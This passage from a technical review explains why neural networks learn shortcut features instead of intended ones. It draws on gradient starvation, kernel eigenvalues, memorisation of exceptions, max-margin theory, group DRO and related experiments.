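4. All 1,000 examples still push towards the intended feature, but with a total strength of only 95, about a fifth of what it was.

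The model can still learn the intended feature, but more slowly. With one exception instead of 50, the remaining push would be about 2, which is 1/250 of its starting strength. With no exceptions, it would keep shrinking towards zero as the model became more confident.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It describes a network trained on cat and dog pictures in which the dogs had been made brighter and the cats darker. The network classified new pictures with the same change perfectly, but failed on unmodified ones. In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), the data were points on a plane, and shifting them slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes was enough to make a network ignore their vertical position. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves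 a related result for the early steps of training in a two-layer network. If the shortcut has much less noise relative to its signal than the intended feature does, the output depends almost entirely on the shortcut, even though the intended feature is more predictive.

### The kernel account

The *neural tangent kernel* makes it possible to calculate how fast a network learns each feature. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. This value may be high for two photographs with the same background. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training.

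For $n$ training examples and a single output, the kernel is a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples, and each pattern has an eigenvalue $\kappa_i$. With squared loss, training reduces the error in each pattern independently, in proportion to

$$e^{-\eta\kappa_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ the training time. A network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

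In one example, a linear model has two inputs. The intended feature is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The shortcut is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. After division by the number of examples, the two nonzero eigenvalues are about 100.8 and 0.19. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue is almost the same as the shortcut's values, while learning the other pattern requires telling the two features apart. With $\eta=1$, the shortcut contributes 0.88 to the size of the output by time 0.05, and the intended feature only 0.02. The two contributions become equal at about time 3.4, and until then the model misclassifies every example where the shortcut's sign differs from the label. The intended feature reaches half of its final influence at time 3.6, compared with 0.7 without the shortcut.

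With enough training, this linear model stops using the shortcut, which fits with the small bias of Hermann and colleagues' linear networks. They also used the kernel to prove that availability biases a two-layer ReLU network but not a very wide linear one. (A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.) By their formula, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. To be favoured over an intended feature with 90% predictivity, a shortcut with 85% predictivity would need to be only 1.24 times as strong in the input, while a shortcut with 60% predictivity would need to be about nine times as strong as an intended feature with 99%. The proof assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. It also shows only the direction of the bias, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity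 measure.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption that the examples lie close together. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The directions of these large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They can also keep more influence after training. If the clusters' centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

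$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+\sigma^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the examples and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. This has the same form as the ridge shrinkage factor, with the variance in place of λ. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. These are the best linear weights for the training distribution, so neither longer training nor more data of the same kind would change them. A penalty on large outputs did not remove the imbalance either, which suggests that a preference for wide margins is not the only cause of shortcuts.

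Lim and colleagues also measure availability in real networks by how closely a set of labels $g$ aligns with the largest eigenvalues:

$$A=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the kernel. For a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on both bird and celebrity photographs. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so some of this alignment was to be expected. A test with handwritten digits is more convincing. Enlarging a corner patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels raised the patch's availability, and they had controlled the patch themselves.

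### Why XOR comes later

The intended feature can be much harder to learn if it depends on a combination of inputs, as in the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, where the label depends on whether two of the $d$ input values differ. Neither value predicts the label by itself, so a unit gets almost no useful signal until it combines them. The shortcut needs only one weight. Their proof follows a two-layer ReLU network through three phases:

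- In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow by a similar percentage per step, but they also get a small fixed boost at each step that is roughly $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the shortcut's. They stay far behind.
- For most of the training, the network is already confident on the ordinary examples, so their gradients shrink exponentially and the XOR weights barely grow.

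The theorem doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR with longer training or more frequent exceptions. If a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy, as in the count of gradients. For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

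$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The intended feature eventually overtakes the shortcut, but much later when exceptions are rare. In the simulations, the units that learned XOR were largely separate from those that kept the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found in experiments that networks retain shortcut features after learning the intended one, and that even a shortcut only slightly simpler than the intended feature can slow learning substantially.

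### Where in the network the shortcut arises

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much different layers contribute to a shortcut. They divided each of four kinds of pretrained image network into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and the others on matching images without it, then tested the combined network on images without the shortcut.

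In one task, a handwritten digit in the corner of a photograph matched the photograph's class in at least 127 of every 128 training images. This raised ResNet-18's error rate from 4.3% to 25.3%. The researchers' measurements imply the following error rates for mixed training:

| First five blocks | Last block | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| without shortcut | without shortcut | 4.3% |
| without shortcut | with shortcut | about 4% |
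| with shortcut | without shortcut | about 9% |
| with shortcut | with shortcut | 25.3% |

When the first five blocks trained without the shortcut, the last block did not learn the shortcut from images that contained it, presumably because the earlier blocks passed on little information about the corner digit. Earlier blocks that trained with the shortcut still passed on most of what the last block needed to classify the object, but the last block used that information only when it trained on images without the shortcut.

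Tsoy and Konstantinov call these two processes *encoding* the shortcut and *forgetting* the intended feature. Across the networks and the three tasks with the strongest shortcuts, 67% to 88% of the forgetting happened in the last block. Encoding happened earlier, in blocks that varied with the network and the task. For the corner digit, 80% of the encoding happened in the second and third blocks of a transformer, while in the three convolutional networks the fourth block contributed most. When gender was a shortcut for hair colour, about 60% of the encoding happened in the fifth block, probably because recognising gender takes more processing than recognising a digit. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any network.

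### When the intended feature is simpler

Many papers attribute shortcuts to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions. But this tendency favours a shortcut only if it is simpler than the intended feature. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that shortcuts that were harder to learn than the intended feature did no harm.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use from the number of training examples $N$. They assume that it behaves like a program that compresses the labels as far as possible. A rule then costs

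$$L+N\cdot D$$

bits, where $L$ is the length of the rule's description and $D$ the number of bits per example that it wastes compared with the best predictor. Suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example. The shortcut is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper beyond that.

They tested this on handwritten digits that also had a colour and a pattern of pixels along the edge. To estimate $L$ for a feature, they trained networks on data where only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss from before the networks had learned it. A simple feature in this sense is one that a network can learn from few examples. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which networks changed features.

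More data had opposite effects in the two main experiments. When colour was the shortcut, larger datasets moved networks from colour to the digit's shape, which was the intended feature. When edge patterns were the shortcut, larger datasets moved networks from shape to the patterns. The patterns were more predictive than shape but harder to learn, because there were many of them. Simplicity bias therefore led networks to use shape at moderate dataset sizes, and they switched to the patterns when they had more data.

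The same bias usually works against overfitting features, because a rule that fits many labels by coincidence tends to be long and irregular. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on 16-bit strings labelled by whether a hidden set of eight of those bits contained an odd number of ones. With 8,000 training examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, both a transformer and a fully connected network learned the rule and classified new strings correctly, although they could have fitted the training set by memorising it. The bias protects less against overfitting when data are scarce, because a few memorised labels can have a shorter description than the rule.

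In another of Paren's experiments, simplicity bias hindered learning. Five simple features each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, more complex one always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer fitted nearly all the training labels but mostly failed to learn the sixth feature when it involved ten or more bits. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used more regularisation, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

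### Same data, different model

Predictivity depends only on the data, so it can't explain why two models trained on the same examples use different features. Availability also depends on the model, so reliance on a shortcut could change with the architecture, the training procedure or earlier training, even if every feature matches the label as often as before.

Experiments support this. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit and did no better than chance when it had to rely on the photograph. Changing the activation function alone could shift its reliance towards either half of the image. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more similar speeds.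 The shortcut was a single pixel added to images of digits. Muon gave better results than gradient descent when the pixel was bright but worse results when it was faint, so neither optimiser is safer in general.

To help explain which feature a model ends up using, availability must be measured independently of that outcome. Marty and colleagues did this by measuring how quickly networks learned each feature on its own. In pretrained language models, researchers can measure before fine-tuning how easily a feature can be extracted. A 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, cited in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), found that this measure and the evidence in the fine-tuning data together predict how much a model uses a feature. The 2023 paper found that models also favour more extractable features when fine-tuning uses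 rewards instead of labelled examples.

Pretraining can also make the intended feature more available. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested versions of the language model RoBERTa on tasks where a surface feature and a grammatical one predicted the label equally well. The models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but they began to favour grammatical ones only after more than a billion words. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to the surface feature in the fine-tuning data before they switched to the grammatical one.

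## How memorising the exceptions lets a model keep a shortcut

An easily extracted shortcut has the advantage early in training, but it points to the wrong label on the exceptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, if the shortcut is strong and frequent enough, the expected loss is at first below 0.69 (the loss from guessing between two labels) on ordinary examples and above it on exceptions. The model could remove the remaining loss by learning the intended feature, but with enough capacity it can memorise the exceptions instead. The shortcut then fits most of the training set, overfitting features fit the rest, and the training loss falls to zero with little use of the intended feature.

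On new data, the shortcut still works for ordinary examples, but the overfitting features don't help with new exceptions.

### Fitting 1,000 examples with a shortcut and noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, demonstrated this with a linear classifier and an intended feature that is always right. Each input is a list of 300 values:

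- The first value is the shortcut. It is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label, +1 or −1, in 90% of training examples.
- The second value is the intended feature, which equals the label.
- The other 298 values are random noise with variance 1, different for every example.

A classifier that used only the second value would never make a mistake. Puli and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, then tested it on 1,000 examples where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training label right, with a loss of around one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of new ordinary examples and about 30% of new exceptions.

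To see how noise can fit the exceptions, let $\delta_i$ be the noise values of example $i$ and $y_i$ its label. One way to choose the weights on the noise is to add up the patterns of the roughly 100 exceptions, each multiplied by its label:

$$w_{\text{noise}}=\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{exceptions}}y_i\,\delta_i .$$

For each of these exceptions, the example's own pattern moves the output towards the right label by about $298\gamma$. The other 99 patterns add a random amount, typically about $172\gamma$ in either direction. An ordinary example has no pattern of its own in the sum, so its output shifts only by a random amount of about the same size. The noise weights therefore correct the exceptions on average, while the shortcut still classifies the ordinary examples.

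In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with and without the noise. Both classifiers learned the shortcut first. The one trained without noise then switched to the intended feature and classified new exceptions correctly, while the one trained with noise memorised the exceptions and kept using the shortcut.

Real networks show signs of the same process. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for each training photograph of a waterbird or landbird depended on having trained on that photograph. The dependence was greater for birds on the wrong background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorisation to a small set of neurons, which strongly affect training accuracy on exceptions but barely affect it on ordinary examples.

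### When the data outgrow the noise

With $d$ noise values and $k$ exceptions, an exception's own pattern contributes a correction of about $\gamma d$, and the other patterns add a random disturbance of about $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. The ratio of correction to disturbance is $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 1.7 in the experiment. With 10,000 examples and the same 298 noise values, there would be about 1,000 exceptions and the ratio would fall to 0.55. The disturbance would then usually be larger than the correction.

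Other choices of noise weights can do better than this simple sum. But if the noise is normally distributed and a tenth of the examples are exceptions, a linear classifier can fit every label with the shortcut and noise alone only when there are at most about 3.9 examples per noise value. With 298 noise values, the limit is about 1,160 examples, so the experiment with 1,000 was just inside it. With 2,000 examples, the classifier could get every training label right only by using the intended feature.

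More data of the same kind can weaken a shortcut by making its exceptions too numerous to memorise. For this to work, the intended feature must be sufficient to classify the examples, and the amount of noise the model can use to memorise them must stay fixed. A developer who also moves to larger images or a larger model may lose the benefit, because either change can let the model memorise more exceptions. Language models, for example, can memorise more text as their number of parameters grows.

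### The max-margin theorem

When several classifiers fit all the training labels, the training method determines which one the model learns. The *margin* of an example is its label, +1 or −1, times the model's output, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. If a linear classifier can fit every label, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the direction of the *max-margin* solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

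A model that uses only the intended feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum. But the shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, which the noise has to raise by 2. When the number of noise values $d$ is much larger than the number of exceptions $k$, the noise weights add roughly $4k/d$. With 100 exceptions and 3,000 noise values, the shortcut and noise together need a sum of squares of about 0.17, much less than the 1 needed for the intended feature.

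Puli and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $d$ the length of the input and $B$ the factor that scales up the shortcut. For large enough $n$, there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that if

$$k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1k\ln(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{\frac dk},$$

then the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$. Its accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%. The condition on $d$ ensures that there is enough noise to memorise the exceptions, and the condition on $B$ keeps the shortcut cheap compared with that noise.

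The constant $C_1$ in the proof is over five million. For 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the theorem would need more than four billion dimensions. Puli and colleagues also derive a version for classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, but with the same constant it needs over 100 million examples to allow even one exception. These conditions are sufficient but probably far from necessary.

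A preference for wide margins doesn't fully explain the experiment with 300 dimensions, where the shortcut and noise need a sum of squares of at least 1.2, more than the intended feature needs. The order in which the model learns the features probably matters too.

Bayat and colleagues state a similar theorem that only requires $d$ to be much larger than the logarithm of $n$. That condition seems too weak, because the logarithm of a million is about 14, so 1,400 noise values would meet it, but a model could not use them to memorise 100,000 exceptions.

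### Uniform margins

A classifier that uses only a perfect intended feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on the shortcut tends to give ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins. For their linear example, they prove that when there are more training examples than dimensions, any classifier with exactly equal positive margins must put all its weight on the intended feature. Each example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, and weights on random noise can't satisfy more equations than there are weights.

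Ordinary cross-entropy always falls as a margin grows, so it never discourages large margins. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that fall up to some margin and rise beyond it. The simplest of the four adds a penalty on the squared output:

$$L\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda f(x)^2 .$$

Unlike weight decay, this penalises large outputs whatever weights produce them. In the linear example, all four losses reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

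The gains were smaller on real data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, with settings chosen on validation data that had shortcut labels:

| Task | Ordinary training | Four uniform-margin losses |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, with gender as the shortcut | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds, with background as the shortcut | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| Toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

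Without shortcut labels in the validation data, ordinary training scored 57.5% on hair colour and the new losses scored 70.3% to 76.7%. These networks have more parameters than training examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They could also equalise the margins by memorising. Lim and colleagues found that a penalty on large outputs left shortcuts in place in clustered data, which is another reason to doubt that the new losses remove shortcuts completely.

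Bayat and colleagues instead try to remove the benefit of memorisation. They train two networks on separate halves of the data, and each network predicts the labels of the half it hasn't seen. These predictions can't draw on memorised labels, so they tend to be wrong on exceptions. The researchers correct the predicted probabilities for typical errors, then add their logarithms to the outputs of a new network during training. This lowers the loss on examples that the earlier predictions got right and raises it on those they got wrong.

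Without any shortcut labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on the birds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on hair colour. An earlier method that used the same kind of held-out predictions to divide the data into groups had reached 88.1% and 89.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions rather than from the new way of using them.

### Model size and upweighted exceptions

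Another way to try to force a model to learn the intended feature is to give the exceptions more weight in the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that this worked much better in small networks than in large ones.

Researchers trained networks of widths from 1 to 96 to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blonde men are the rarest group. They weighted the loss so that each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender contributed equally. The narrowest network's worst-group error, meaning its error on the group it classified least accurately, was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new images. As width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to over 60%, even though average test error improved. On a set of bird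 photographs, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best model large enough to fit all the training labels had one of 42.4%.

Without upweighting, model size made little difference. Worst-group error was high throughout, at over 50% on hair colour and about 44% on the birds. The finding is therefore that large models lose the benefit of upweighting, not that small models avoid shortcuts by themselves. Larger models also aren't always worse. Among the image-text models that Sarridis and colleagues compared in 2026, worst-group accuracy on hair colour tended to rise with size.

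Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect of model size by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In their artificial data, the intended feature matches the label in about 84% of examples and the shortcut in 90%. With 3,000 training examples, a model that relied on the intended feature would have to memorise about 480, and one that relied on the shortcut only about 300. The max-margin solution favours the shortcut because memorising fewer examples takes less weight. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with pure noise, or made exceptions as common as ordinary examples, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error than smaller ones.

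This account depends on the intended feature being noisy. In Puli and colleagues' example, the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model that uses it has no exceptions to memorise. Training can still favour the shortcut, because using the intended feature requires larger weights.

Upweighting the exceptions can't change the outcome once the model fits every training example. If an exception has a loss of 0.000001, multiplying it by 100 only raises it to 0.0001. Training a linear classifier that can fit all the labels leads to the same max-margin solution with or without the extra weights.

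Discarding ordinary examples does change that solution, because the model no longer has to fit them. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the images with upweighting. Its average error was about the same, at 11.1% compared with 11.3%. On a balanced subset, a model that relied on gender would have to memorise half of the images, so the shortcut no longer reduces how much the model must memorise.

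### When a weight penalty helps

A stronger penalty on squared weights also helped the large upweighted models, whereas in the two-feature ridge example the penalty moved weight to the shortcut. The companion paper, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), reports the numbers needed to reconcile the two results.

The paper compares ordinary training with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It does this by repeatedly giving more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly. The standard penalty was λ = 0.0001, and the strong one was 0.1 for hair colour and 1 for the birds.

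| Training method and penalty | Hair colour: worst group in training | Hair colour: worst group in test | Birds: worst group in training | Birds: worst group in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard penalty | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 100% | 41.1% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 97.5% | 84.6% |

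A model can misclassify an exception, memorise it or classify it using the intended feature. The training accuracies help to show which of these happened. With the standard penalty, memorising exceptions adds little to the combined loss and penalty that training minimises, so both ordinary training and group DRO fit nearly all the exceptions but do much worse on new ones. With the strong penalty, memorising adds much more. In ordinary training, the model then misclassifies many exceptions, which raises the average loss only slightly because blonde men make up only 0.9% of the CelebA training images and waterbirds on land 1.2% of the bird images. Group DRO makes those mistakes raise the loss much more, so the model does best by using the intended feature.

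As in the ridge example, the strong penalty therefore makes ordinary training worse because the exceptions have too little weight in the average loss to outweigh the shortcut's smaller penalty. A penalty can reduce reliance on the shortcut in this way only if the training set contains exceptions, they have enough weight in the loss, and memorising them incurs a larger penalty than learning the intended feature.

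The last condition depends on the scale of the features. When Puli and colleagues added a weight decay of 10⁻⁸ to an 800-dimensional version of their linear example, test accuracy rose to about 50%, apparently because the model memorised less. Larger penalties gave worse accuracy than no penalty. Producing the same output takes 100 times as much squared weight with the intended feature as with the shortcut, so a penalty strong enough to prevent memorisation also discourages use of the intended feature.

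A strong weight penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for "contradiction", but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

In another comparison from 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method. Upweighting then scored 83.3% on hair colour, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training and 88.9% for group DRO. On the sentence pairs, it scored 64.8%, slightly less than ordinary training.

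Ordinary training may also do better with other settings. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on hair colour with a large learning rate and strong weight decay, over 20 points higher than with some other combinations. They chose a version of the model from early in training, when the loss was still about 0.4 on both ordinary examples and exceptions. They suggest that these settings made training too unstable for the margins to grow large, which had a similar effect to their uniform-margin losses.

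### Shortcut saturation

Balancing a dataset can also do harm, at least in some small artificial tasks. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, and trained each network from 30 random starting points. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on all 2,048 test examples. A run counted as a success if the network classified all of them correctly at any check during training.

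| Share of training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 53% | 77% |

(Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input.)

A stronger shortcut made one-layer networks with one head less likely to learn the sum rule, but made two-layer networks more likely to. Chou and Hoang propose *shortcut saturation* as the reason. Once a network follows the shortcut confidently, ordinary examples have almost no loss and produce very small gradients, while the exceptions still produce large ones. A two-layer network may have enough capacity to learn the sum rule in response, but in a one-layer network the two rules compete for the same weights.

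At a share of 90%, the gradient from exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from ordinary examples in the two-layer, two-head networks. It was about 9 times as large in the one-layer, one-head networks, which never learned the sum rule. Any network that follows the shortcut with 90% confidence should show a factor of 9, because it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 on an exception and 0.1 on an ordinary example. Larger gradients from exceptions therefore aren't enough for a network to learn the intended feature.

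The result at 50% needs a different interpretation from the others because the shortcut does not help predict the label there. A network that fails at 50% has failed to learn the sum rule, rather than relied on the shortcut. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at 50%. The same number of training examples covers about 10% of the possible sequences in the easier version, compared with 0.5% in the original. An informative shortcut may therefore help mainly when the intended feature is very hard to learn from the available data.

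Other variations support the effect of imbalance more than the effect of depth. In one, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number, so a shortcut that was right a third of the time carried no information. The two-layer, two-head networks never succeeded when the shortcut was right that often, but they succeeded in 93% of runs when it was right 15% of the time and in 90% when it was right 50% of the time. When the shortcut used the largest number instead, a one-layer network did better than every two-layer one, with a success rate of up to 50%.

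With weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score at a share of 90%, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang's evidence for saturation is correlational, since they didn't alter the gradients directly to see whether the outcome changed.

They also didn't test upweighting, group DRO or removing ordinary examples from an existing dataset, so their results don't contradict the gains from balancing photographs. They didn't test shares above 90% in the odd-or-even tasks, and in the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the shortcut stayed dominant when exceptions were rare enough.
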